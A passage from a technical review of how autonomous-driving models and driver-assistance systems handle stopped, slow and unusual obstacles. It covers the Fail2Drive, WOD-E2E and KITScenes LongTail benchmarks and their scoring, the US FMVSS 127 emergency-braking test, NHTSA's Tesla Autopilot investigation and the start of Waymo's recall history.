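Some models also respond to free space in simpler settings. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars on opposite sides of a road and reduced the gap between them from 3.64 m to zero. They ran each model 12 times at widths too narrow to pass safely. TF++ and TFv6 stopped every time, and HiP-AD stopped 11 times. One trained version of PlanT 2.0 stopped 3 times and two others never stopped, while SimLingo drove into the gap every time. The test is evidence that some models take account of available width, but parked cars are familiar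 objects in CARLA, so it does not show that TF++ would stop for hay bales.

The type of object also mattered less when there was plenty of room. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects, including a cone, a playground slide and a barbecue grill, half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 m free. TF++, SimLingo and HiP-AD passed all of them without contact in every run. TFv6 stayed behind the vending machine and the plastic chair in two of three runs each, and passed everything else. Gerstenecker and colleagues' explanation therefore fits obstacles that require a lane change or a long wait better than those that need only a small sideways movement.

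### Small samples, odd scenes and simulated objects

With 100 pairs and 17 classes, Fail2Drive has about six pairs per class. SimLingo's 87% collision rate with pedestrians is consistent with 13 collisions in 15 runs, possibly from five routes driven three times each. If so, one route changing from failure to success would lower that rate by 20 percentage points. Results for a missing sign or missing cones are based on even fewer routes because they use only part of the ConstructionPermutations class. Drops from 100 to 0 are too large to dismiss as chance, but small differences between models within one class mean little.

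CARLA adds some randomness. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched until a collision and then diverged. The two routes in a pair can therefore score differently even when the change between them had no effect. The overall results are more reliable because they combine 100 pairs, each driven three times.

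The gap would remain without the scenes of a wall painted with a road, which critics could call unrealistic. If Wall accounts for five of the 100 pairs and success there fell from 100% to 0, leaving it out would reduce the average relative drop of the four stronger models from 26% to about 21%. Other scenes, such as roadworks with a missing sign and badly parked cars, show ordinary events on real roads.

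A more serious objection is that everything is simulated. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA looks only partly realistic, and they do not claim that the results carry over to real roads. CARLA also has very few kinds of obstacle for models to learn from. A system trained on real driving will have seen far more, so it has less opportunity to learn that every obstacle comes with the same row of cones. The 22.8% drop is therefore not an estimate for any commercial vehicle.

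### Newer models

Newer models score higher on Fail2Drive than older ones but lose about the same proportion of their successes when the obstacle is changed. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang et al., 2026) reports results for five of the newer models.

| Model | Success, standard routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% |
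| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | −29.8% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% |

The average drop for these five is 22.0%, almost the same as for the original seven. BridgeDrive fails on 5% of the standard routes and 25% of the altered ones, so the changes make it five times as likely to fail.

BLUE modifies SimLingo, which normally generates text before choosing its path. Ling and colleagues found that the text improved driving on 14.5% of Bench2Drive routes and made it worse on 23.6%. They added a small network that decides at each moment whether to generate text, and left the rest of SimLingo unchanged. Success rose by about four to five percentage points on both the standard and the altered routes. The gap between them stayed almost the same, so the change improved SimLingo's driving in general but did not make it less sensitive to unfamiliar events.

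BridgeDrive has the best success rate on the altered routes of any learned model in the comparison, but Bulat and colleagues found that it drove on instead of stopping in all 12 runs where the closing gap between parked cars was too narrow. In its collisions on that road, it pushed a parked car by up to 55 m.

Adding a safety check to an existing model has reduced the gap more than most new models have. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks each proposed path against fixed rules before the vehicle follows it. If the rules reject every path, a vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as braking, going round the obstacle or reversing, and the system checks that too. With this system, BridgeDrive's success rate on the altered routes rose from 75.0% to 85.3%, while its success rate on the standard routes barely changed. SparseDriveV2, a weaker camera-based model, improved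 from 52.7% to 81.0% on the altered routes.

The system also includes newly trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so the checks do not explain all of the improvement. In tests with SparseDriveV2 over both sets of routes, rule checks alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route but lowered success from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the vehicle often braked and had no other plan. Better information about the scene raised success to 74.0%, and the alternative manoeuvres raised it to 83.4% but also increased collisions from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. Obstacles that the vehicle has to steer round remain the main weakness of *AutoAgent0*. It avoids many of the collisions but often stops in front of the obstacle because none of its manoeuvres fits the space.

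## WOD-E2E: rare events mined from Waymo's driving logs

Xu and colleagues at Waymo built WOD-E2E by searching the company's driving logs for rare events that its vehicles had encountered, whereas designers invented the obstacles in Fail2Drive. The dataset has 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, from both automated and manual driving. A model receives images from eight cameras covering all directions, the vehicle's recent path and speed, and a command to go left, right or straight. It then predicts the vehicle's path for the next five seconds. The model has to find cones in the images because no simulator supplies their positions.

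The training set has 2,037 recordings, the validation set 479 and the test set 1,505. Some cities appear only in the test set.

### Searching the logs

The search starts from labels that Waymo's software automatically adds to its recordings, which cover the map and each object's type, position, and past and predicted movement. Xu and colleagues wrote rules that use these labels to sort driving into 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, foreign objects, special vehicles, "spotlight" and others. For the spotlight category, they used Gemini, Google's language model, to search the database for particular unusual objects. People then reviewed the candidates and removed those that were not long-tail events.

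In their supplement, Xu and colleagues list what qualifies a scene for each category. These are the criteria for three of them.

| Category | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Construction | A road closure changes the route, a person in uniform directs traffic, or roadworks leave the surface in an abnormal condition |
| Foreign objects | An animal is on the road, debris such as a large box, glass or metal lies in the vehicle's path, or the road is flooded, badly degraded or has a fire beside it |
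| Special vehicles | An emergency vehicle blocks the road because of an accident or construction, or the ego vehicle has to pull over for one |

Static obstacles and slow movers have no categories of their own. Going round a blocked vehicle can count as a multi-lane manoeuvre, and a group of cyclists falls under the cyclist category. The special vehicles category includes only emergency vehicles, so a slow street sweeper would probably enter the dataset only if the driver overtook it on a narrow road or the spotlight search found it. Lane changes, usually made to avoid a collision or an obstacle, make up 10.3% of the recorded behaviour.

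Searching by description avoids the problem that Hallgarten and colleagues had in nuPlan, where searching for low planner scores mostly turned up simulator faults and basic mistakes. But it can only find events that Waymo's vehicles encountered and that the labels describe, so it is most likely to miss the objects that are hardest to perceive. For example, if the software failed to detect a wooden pallet lying flat in the road, the pallet would have no label for a rule to use.

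### What the 0.03% measures

Xu and colleagues tested the search on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The automatic step kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and roughly 30% of that survived human review:

6,888 × 0.30 / 6,391,012 ≈ 0.03%

That is about 2,070 miles, or one mile in every 3,100. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the rules page for a competition on this dataset, gives a figure of less than 0.003%, but the mileage supports 0.03%.

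The figure is a share of distance and does not give the number of events. If each event covered 200 m of road, 2,070 miles would contain about 16,700 events, or about one per 380 miles of all logged driving. If events were shorter, the same mileage would contain more of them.

This share is also closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all long-tail driving. Reviewers saw only what the search had selected, so they could remove false alarms but not add events the rules had missed. If one in a thousand of the other 6.38 million miles contained a long-tail event, the true share would be about 0.13%, four times as high. Reviewing a random sample of the rejected driving would show how much long-tail driving the search missed.

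Xu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes in WOD-E2E and other driving datasets from 0 to 100, using front-camera images. The top-rated tenth of WOD-E2E scenes averaged about 93, and WOD-E2E scored higher than the other datasets at every top percentage compared. These ratings are weaker evidence than the mileage. The instructions defined rarity partly by complexity and risk, so a busy but common junction could score highly. Gemini had also helped to find the spotlight scenes, so its ratings of those scenes are not independent of the search.

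### Rating three possible paths

A driver approaching a closed lane might reasonably either slow down and wait or move over early. WOD-E2E therefore compares a predicted path with three possible paths that people have rated.

Raters watch the recording and choose the moment when the event is visible and the vehicle has begun to respond. A separate prediction model generates up to 64 paths from that point. The researchers group these by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and give the raters a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three, including at least one example of good driving, and score each from 0 to 10.

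Every path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. A path whose only fault is a collision would still score 8 if these rules are read literally, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. Raters may well be stricter in practice, but the published rules do not require it.

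The Rater Feedback Score then measures how close the model's prediction comes to a rated path. For each rated path, it is

score = r × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

where r is the path's rating and m is the prediction's distance from it, measured in tolerances. To find m, divide the error along the road by the tolerance in that direction, do the same for the sideways error, and take the larger result. Inside the tolerance, m is at most 1 and the prediction earns the full rating. Outside it, the score falls quickly.

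When the rated path starts at 11 m/s or more, the tolerances are 4 m along the road and 1 m sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m after five. They shrink at lower starting speeds, reaching half those distances below 1.4 m/s. The final score is the average of the results at three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4.

The two published descriptions differ in some details. Xu and colleagues use whichever of the three rated paths gives the highest score, whereas Waymo uses the nearest. If a prediction lies within the tolerance of a path rated 10 but is closer to one rated 5, it scores 10 under the first rule and 5 under the second. Waymo also applies the minimum of 4 only to predictions outside every tolerance region, so a prediction that closely follows a path rated 2 scores 2, but one outside all three regions scores 4.

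### Following a slow construction vehicle

In one scene that Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the score, a construction vehicle moves slowly ahead of the ego vehicle. Raters gave a score of 10 to a path that carefully follows the construction vehicle. The model predicted nearly the same path and also scored 10.

The following distances are invented to show the calculation. If the rated path starts at 6.2 m/s, the tolerances are multiplied by

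0.5 + 0.5 × (6.2 − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4) = 0.75

This allows an error of 3 m along the road after three seconds and 5.4 m after five. A prediction that is 2 m too far forward at three seconds and 4 m at five scores 10. One that is 3.6 m and then 6.5 m too far forward exceeds both tolerances by about 20%, so it scores about 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3.

The tolerance can also give a high score to a path that ends in a collision. For example, the path rated 10 might end 5 m behind the construction vehicle. A prediction that is 2.5 m too far forward after three seconds and 5.2 m too far after five would be within both tolerances and score 10, although it would end 20 cm inside the other vehicle. A sideways tolerance of 1.8 m is similarly generous beside a row of cones. Waymo reasonably made the tolerance along the road especially wide because distance is hard to judge from camera images.

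The minimum of 4 also gives some very different failures the same score. In another example, every rated path turns left, but the model turns right and scores 4. A safe stop would also score 4 if it were far from all three rated paths.

### Leaderboard results

Waymo ran the first competition on this dataset from 31 March to 22 May 2025 (Waymo, 2025). There is no formal competition in 2026, according to Waymo's *Challenges*, but the leaderboard is still open. It averages the Rater Feedback Score over the 11 categories.

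*NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares its planner with earlier entries. Many camera-based planners compress each image into a small set of numbers before planning. NTR trains the planner to reconstruct hidden parts of the image's features from these numbers, so that they retain more useful detail. The entries for NTR and RAP each combine several models. In the table, a higher rater score and a lower distance error are better.

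| Model | Rater score | Distance error over 5 s | Construction | Intersections | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTR | 8.05 | 2.64 m | 8.82 | 8.12 | 8.08 | 7.92 |
| RAP | 8.04 | 2.65 m | 8.69 | 8.18 | 8.03 | 7.76 |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 2.74 m | 8.36 | 8.14 | 7.95 | 7.83 |
| IRL-VLA | 7.89 | 2.82 m | 8.44 | 7.98 | 7.92 | 7.78 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 m | 8.25 | 7.97 | 7.93 | 7.72 |
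| HMVLM | 7.74 | 3.07 m | 8.67 | 7.90 | 7.86 | 7.39 |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 m | 7.96 | 7.71 | 7.59 | 7.32 |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.53 | 3.02 m | 8.27 | 7.62 | 7.67 | 7.52 |
| DrivePI | 7.52 | 2.91 m | 8.25 | 7.83 | 7.93 | 7.70 |
| OpenEMMA | 6.32 | 4.11 m | 6.33 | 6.74 | 6.68 | 5.97 |

Waymo's baseline is a version of Gemini Flash that Xu and colleagues trained only on WOD-E2E. Its input is one small image combining all eight camera views, with no earlier frames. *SUV* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer planner, designed around a single front camera, that scored 7.94.

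The best entries are too close to rank. NTR leads RAP by 0.003 points, but two copies of NTR that differed only in random seed scored 7.998 and 7.945. The gain from the NTR training method is more convincing. The method raised an otherwise identical planner's score from 7.71 to 8.00, about five times the difference between the seeds.

Among the four categories, every model except OpenEMMA scored highest on construction, and all ten scored lowest on cyclists. Work zones are not necessarily easy, though. A scene's maximum score is the rating of its best path, which varies between 6 and 10, so construction scenes may have better-rated paths. The score also covers only five seconds, so a vehicle that correctly waits behind cones for that long can score 10 without getting past them.

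The leading models score slightly higher on these four categories than they do overall. If all 11 categories count equally, the other seven, which include foreign objects and special vehicles, average 7.94 for NTR and 7.97 for RAP.

Training on rare events made surprisingly little difference in one of Waymo's experiments. Xu and colleagues found that adding WOD-E2E's training data raised a model's score on an internal test set from 7.14 to 7.22. Using several cameras then raised it to 7.30, and sampling several answers raised it to 7.39.

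### Distance error and rater score

The four best models in the table are the same by distance error and by rater score, but the rankings differ for the rest. FROST-Drive is fifth by rater score and ninth by distance error, and DrivePI is the reverse. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two measures across 19 leaderboard entries. WayNet, one of those entries, had among the lowest distance errors but a lower rater score than most.

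Yuan and colleagues point out that the two measures may rank models differently. A prediction that follows the second-best path may earn a good rating even if it is far from the best one. The leaderboard measures distance from the highest-rated path, so it does not reward copying a poor recorded drive, but it still uses only one path.

The minimum score may explain more of the disagreement. Near a path rated 10, the score falls to the minimum of 4 when the error is about 1.4 times the tolerance, which is 10 m along the road after five seconds at full speed. An error of 40 m also scores 4. A few very large errors can therefore give a model a poor average distance but take few points off its rater score. This may be true of FROST-Drive, whose average error over the first three seconds is 2.5 m, about twice that of most models in the table.

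The choice of measure also affects training. Poutine and AutoVLA both use reinforcement learning, but Poutine's reward is the Rater Feedback Score and AutoVLA's is distance error. Poutine gained much more from reinforcement learning, a difference Xu and colleagues attribute to the reward. But optimising a model for the test's measure can raise its score without making it drive better. A closed-loop test of the two models would help to separate these effects.

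### A partial check in closed loop

Xu and colleagues tested the Rater Feedback Score against simulation, although not with the models on the leaderboard. In Waymo's simulator, Waymax, they made the ego vehicle follow paths with known ratings while other road users reacted, and measured collisions, progress and departures from the road. The path with the best Rater Feedback Score was also the best by these measures in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest distance error.

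This is good evidence that the ratings contain useful information about safety. It is weaker evidence of how a model would drive, because the ego vehicle followed a fixed path and never had to correct a mistake. Xu and colleagues also argue that measures of this kind are unreliable in unusual scenes, where driving off the road may be the right way to avoid a collision, so it is unclear whether the raters or the simulator were wrong in the other 18%.

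WOD-E2E itself remains open-loop. Xu and colleagues chose this because realistic simulation of camera images would take too much computing power.

### Clues to the right answer

The vehicle's recent path may also give models a hint about how to respond. Raters choose a moment when the vehicle has already begun to act, so the path may include the start of braking or steering, which a model could continue without recognising the obstacle. Scoring the same models without images, or from one second earlier, would show how much the path helps.

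The direction command may reveal even more at a closed road, because Waymo derives it from the route the vehicle took over the following ten seconds. If the vehicle turned left to avoid roadworks that closed the street ahead, the model may already have "go left" as its command. The command does not help with a closed lane, because it does not include lane changes or small movements around obstacles.

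### KITScenes LongTail

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, sought out rare events more directly than Waymo did. For their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, they drove around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest for two years on routes with many construction zones, then selected 1,000 nine-second scenes, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. Their standard of rarity is looser than Waymo's. They count night driving as long-tail because about 88% of nuScenes takes place by day, and they include some ordinary intersections to test whether models follow instructions.

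Their Multi-Maneuver Score also compares a prediction with three reference paths. A path like the expert driver's can score up to 10 points, one with the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable one that ignores the instruction up to 4. A path that leaves the road without a crash scores 1, and one that crashes scores 0. Jerky or winding driving lowers the score of the first three kinds of path by up to 2 points. A prediction that matches none of the references scores 3.5 before any such deduction.

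This score can be 0 for a crash, which the Rater Feedback Score's minimum normally prevents. But it counts a prediction as a crash only if it resembles a reference path that ends in one. Each scene has three reference paths, so some crashes will match none of them and can still score 3.5.

Wagner and colleagues compared their score with CARLA's closed-loop driving score on routes driven by SimLingo. The correlation was 0.59. For distance error it was −0.45, where a negative value is expected because larger errors should mean worse driving. Their score accounts for about 35% of the variation in driving scores, so it is better than distance error but still a weak substitute for a closed-loop test.

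The best model, Alpamayo 2, scored 5.06 out of 10. Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the models' paths matched their written reasoning. In one scene, a model's written reasoning was that the right side of its lane was closed ahead and that it would slow down and steer slightly left, but its path went straight on at the same speed. Even the most consistent of the ten models carried out all its stated actions in only about half of the scenes. For eight of the ten, feeding the stated actions into a simple model of the vehicle's motion gave better paths than the models' own, so some of their errors arose in converting sound decisions into paths.

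## Stopped and slow vehicles in track tests and crash investigations

WOD-E2E scores a path over five seconds. At freeway speed, a vehicle that brakes normally must respond to a stationary car while it is still over 140 m away, almost five seconds before it would hit the car. Regulators test braking with real cars on tracks, and crash investigators examine cases where braking failed.

Most of this evidence concerns driver assistance, which leaves a human responsible for driving. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts only when a crash is imminent. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer and control speed continuously, but a driver has to supervise them. A driverless vehicle has no driver to supervise it, so these results do not apply to it directly.

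### How much room a vehicle needs

The gap that a vehicle needs to avoid hitting a slower one ahead is

gap = c × t + c² / (2a)

where c is the closing speed (the difference between the two vehicles' speeds), t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. The first term is the distance lost before the brakes act, and the second is the distance lost while braking.

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), reacts in 1 second and brakes at 4 m/s². For a stopped vehicle, it needs

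30 × 1 + 30² / (2 × 4) = 142.5 m

For a vehicle moving at a steady 8 m/s, the closing speed is 22 m/s, and the gap is

22 × 1 + 22² / (2 × 4) = 82.5 m

The ego vehicle needs less room to avoid hitting a slow vehicle than a stopped one because it only has to slow to 8 m/s, and the vehicle ahead keeps moving as it brakes.

If the ego vehicle detects the stopped vehicle late, at 100 m instead of 142.5 m, it has 70 m left when the brakes act and hits the vehicle at about 18 m/s. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would still prevent the crash because it reduces the required detection distance to about 86 m.

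Other traffic can remove even that margin. If the ego vehicle follows a van at 45 m and the van changes lanes 20 m before a stopped car, the ego vehicle may first detect the car from about 70 m. Braking at 8 m/s², it would then hit the car at about 16 m/s. A planner that keeps a longer following distance, or changes lanes when the van does, has a better chance of avoiding the crash.

### Why radar systems discard stationary objects

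Radar measures the distance to an object and how fast the gap is closing. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s closes on every stationary object straight ahead at 30 m/s, whether the object is a stopped car, a bridge, an overhead sign or a guardrail at the start of a bend. Closing speed alone therefore cannot distinguish the stopped car from the other objects.

Direction could separate them, but conventional car radars measure it much less precisely than distance. At 142.5 m, an error of one degree shifts an object's measured position about 2.5 m sideways, enough to make a car on the hard shoulder appear to be partly in the ego vehicle's lane. A bridge 5 m above the road is only about two degrees above the horizontal at that distance.

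Designers of radar-based systems have therefore tended to discard stationary returns. Some systems brake for a stationary object only if the radar has tracked it moving or a camera also identifies a vehicle. This prevents many false alarms, but the system may brake late or not at all for a car that was already stationary when it came into range. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, a vehicle ahead moving at 8 m/s is easier to pick out because it approaches at 22 m/s while the background approaches at 30 m/s. Radars that measure height and direction more precisely reduce the need for such strict filtering.

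False braking is also dangerous because the vehicle behind may not stop in time. In *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, truck drivers describe false activations caused by guardrails on curves and by overpass shadows. Shadows affect cameras rather than radar, so the trade-off also applies to cameras. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023. Land Line reports 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, with some trucks stopping completely in their lane.

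Tesla drivers have reported sudden braking at higher speeds with nothing ahead in their lane. NHTSA closed its investigation of those complaints, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but did not rule out a defect.

### The US test for emergency braking

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024, requiring automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks weighing up to 4,536 kg. The rule's text in the eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, covers stopped, slower and braking vehicles. In the tests, the vehicle ahead is a dummy car in the same lane, facing the same way as the test vehicle.

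| Vehicle ahead | Ego vehicle's speed | Speed of vehicle ahead | Driver also brakes | Starting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 0 | No | 14–111 m |
| Stopped | 70–100 km/h | 0 | Yes | 97–139 m |
| Slower | 40–80 km/h | 20 km/h | No | 28–83 m |
| Slower | 70–100 km/h | 20 km/h | Yes | 69–111 m |
| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | Same as ego vehicle at first | Both versions | 12–40 m |

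For stopped and slower vehicles, the starting gap is five seconds multiplied by the closing speed. In runs that include driver braking, the tester presses the brake pedal about one second after the collision warning to represent drivers who react but do not brake hard enough.

FMVSS 127 requires full collision avoidance in tests at up to 100 km/h (62 mph) when the driver also brakes, and at up to 80 km/h when the driver does not. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* gives the 62 mph figure without this distinction. AEB must also operate at speeds up to 145 km/h, but its ability to prevent a crash at that speed is not tested on the track.

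The ego vehicle passes a run if it warns the driver, brakes automatically and does not touch the dummy. No warning is required when adaptive cruise control is on. Any contact counts as a failure, regardless of impact speed.

Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to accept, for example, five successful runs out of seven. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) rejects both requests. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would have about an 85% chance of succeeding in at least five of seven runs, but only about a 21% chance of completing all seven without contact. Short test series still call for caution, because a car with a serious weakness can complete seven runs by luck.

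Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars for buyers, also tests how cars brake for stopped, slower and braking cars ahead. FMVSS 127, by contrast, is a legal requirement for selling a car in the United States. NHTSA chose following distances consistent with Euro NCAP's for its braking-vehicle test. According to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, which sells test equipment, the US rule has higher speed thresholds than Euro NCAP's protocols and, unlike them, requires cars to avoid the collision completely.

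### What a pass leaves open

A track test is good evidence of repeatable braking. Testers can use the same dummy at the same speed on the same surface, so a difference in results between two cars probably comes from the cars themselves. They can also examine a near miss without injuring anyone.

However, the track lacks much of what makes stationary objects difficult for radar. FMVSS 127 excludes bridges and overhead signs, and it keeps other objects at least 7.4 m from either side of the vehicle's path. The surface is dry, the path is straight, and tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight without rain or fog. A system that brakes for every strong stationary radar return could pass on such a track, but it would also brake for bridges on a freeway.

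The rule includes two false-activation tests to discourage this. In one, the ego vehicle drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over holes, and its automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's braking. NHTSA acknowledges that two tests cannot cover every cause of false braking and intends to address the rest through defect investigations and recalls.

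A car can also pass the test at 80 km/h without detecting a stopped vehicle from far away. At that speed (22.2 m/s), braking at 9 m/s² takes about 27 m. Adding a full second for detection and warning brings the total to about 50 m, less than half of the 111 m starting gap. The same car could still detect stopped vehicles too late for normal braking at 30 m/s.

The tests also don't cover a fire truck parked diagonally across two lanes, because the rule defines a lead vehicle as one "facing the same direction". The rule's definition of AEB mentions objects, but its collision-avoidance tests use only vehicle and pedestrian dummies. A car can therefore comply without being tested against a barrier, a fallen load or a line of cones in front of a work truck. The ego vehicle should begin to respond at the cones, well before it needs to brake in an emergency for the truck.

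The tests do not cover driving around the obstacle either. The ego vehicle must keep straight during the approach, and a run with a stopped vehicle ends when the ego vehicle stops or hits it. With a slower vehicle, a successful run ends once the ego vehicle has slowed to the same speed. CARLA's simulated scenarios with slow hazards continue past that point because the ego vehicle still has to finish its route. AEB leaves the driver to decide whether to overtake or stay behind, but a driverless vehicle has to make that decision itself.

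### Test results and the disputed deadline

In NHTSA's 2023 tests, the best car avoided contact in every run except three of the five behind a braking dummy vehicle, which it hit at about 5 km/h or less. In the hardest version of the braking-vehicle test, both vehicles start at 80 km/h, 12 m apart. If they brake equally hard, the car behind must start braking within 0.54 seconds of the one ahead to avoid a collision, which is less time than a human driver usually needs to react.

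Progress was clearest with stopped vehicles. NHTSA cites tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, that used a stationary target at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided the target in every run rose from 10% for model year 2023 to 56% for model year 2024. The rule's top speed without driver braking is 80 km/h, which requires about 31% more braking distance than 70 km/h.

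NHTSA argued in 2024 that these results made the 2029 deadline practicable, but it was less optimistic in November 2026. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an NHTSA press release, reports that model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It gives no pass rates, so the size of the problem is unclear. The low-light failures probably involved pedestrians, because the US tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight. The high-speed failures may be more relevant to stopped vehicles.

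On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, with a further year for small ones. The 2029 date still applies unless NHTSA adopts the change, although the press release's title makes the extension sound final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, also sued in January 2025 to block the rule. The National Law Review reports that the court put the case on hold the following month. It was still pending when NHTSA announced its proposal, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French on Boursorama. Carmakers consider the 100 km/h requirement unrealistic and expect the rule to make cars brake unpredictably.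 In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

Neither side in the argument about false braking has measured how much the rule would increase it. The Alliance simulated a driver following a car that brakes suddenly, which shows how a false activation could cause a crash but not how often one would occur. NHTSA's cost-benefit analysis assumed that false braking would stay at its current rate, because the agency lacked the data for a better estimate. The analysis put the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so a small increase in false braking would not reverse the result, but a large one could. NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking.

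### Tesla crashes into stopped emergency vehicles

In January 2018, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a fire truck parked along a freeway in Culver City, California. *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*, by the US law firm Babst Calland, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver relied too heavily on Autopilot, and that Autopilot allowed him to stop paying attention. The NTSB, which investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, later recommended limiting the system to roads where it could operate safely and requiring better driver monitoring. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had acted on neither recommendation by August 2021, Fortune (2021) reported.

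NHTSA opened its own investigation on 13 August 2021, after a series of similar crashes. Babst Calland gives the initial count as 11 crashes, 17 injuries and one death. NHTSA expanded the investigation in June 2022 to cover 830,000 vehicles and listed 16 crashes, 15 injuries and one death, according to Fortune (2022). The injury count fell while the crash count rose, so NHTSA must have revised either its list of crashes or its injury counts.

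CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Upgrades Tesla Investigation Into Emergency Vehicle Crashes* (2022) quotes the regulator's analysis of the 16 crashes. Collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of them, and AEB intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the vehicle less than one second before impact. In crashes with available video, the footage indicated that the driver could have seen the hazard an average of about 8 seconds before impact.

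At 30 m/s, a car travels 240 m in 8 seconds, nearly 100 m more than the 142.5 m needed for normal braking, but only 30 m in one second. A driver who first reacted when Autopilot disengaged, and needed a second to reach the brake, would hit the vehicle without slowing. An attentive driver could therefore have avoided the crashes, but not one who relied on Autopilot's disengagement as a warning.

NHTSA selected cases that ended in a crash, so these figures leave out cases in which the system or the driver stopped in time. They therefore do not show how often Autopilot or AEB fails to stop for an emergency vehicle. To calculate a failure rate, NHTSA would also need to know how many stopped emergency vehicles Tesla cars had approached with Autopilot engaged.

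By the end, the investigation covered much more than emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing report, covers 956 reported crashes. NHTSA excluded 489 because the information was insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number | Share |
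|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 | 45% |
| Car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering | 111 | 24% |
| Car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 | 31% |

The 211 frontal crashes include crashes into other vehicles and obstacles, not only stopped emergency vehicles. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

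NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. The agency found the same pattern across all Tesla models and hardware versions, so its findings do not identify radar filtering or any other sensor problem as the cause. They also do not show how much difference better sensors would have made. Earlier detection might have prevented some of the frontal crashes even with an inattentive driver.

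Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023 for all its models equipped with any version of Autopilot. The recall was meant to make driver warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode was active. The closing report describes no change to how the cars detect stopped vehicles.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, but opened a separate inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. A convincing answer would require crash rates before and after the recall for similar amounts and types of driving with Autopilot, because the number of crashes could also fall if drivers used the system less.

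## Waymo's recalls over poles, gates and closed freeway lanes

After Tesla's recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new software had fixed the problem. The same question arose about Waymo's software in 2026, when its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes, received an update and then entered closed lanes again. No one in these vehicles was supervising the driving, so Waymo's system had to recognise and respond to each closure.

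US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update, which Waymo can send to its whole fleet because it owns every vehicle. A recall therefore doesn't mean that the vehicles leave the road, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* explains. A recall covers every vehicle running the affected software, including those that never made the mistake. Waymo writes the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, so the causes they give are the company's findings, not the regulator's.

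### A towed truck and a utility pole

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, covered 444 vehicles and followed two minor collisions in Arizona, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo vehicle hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup.

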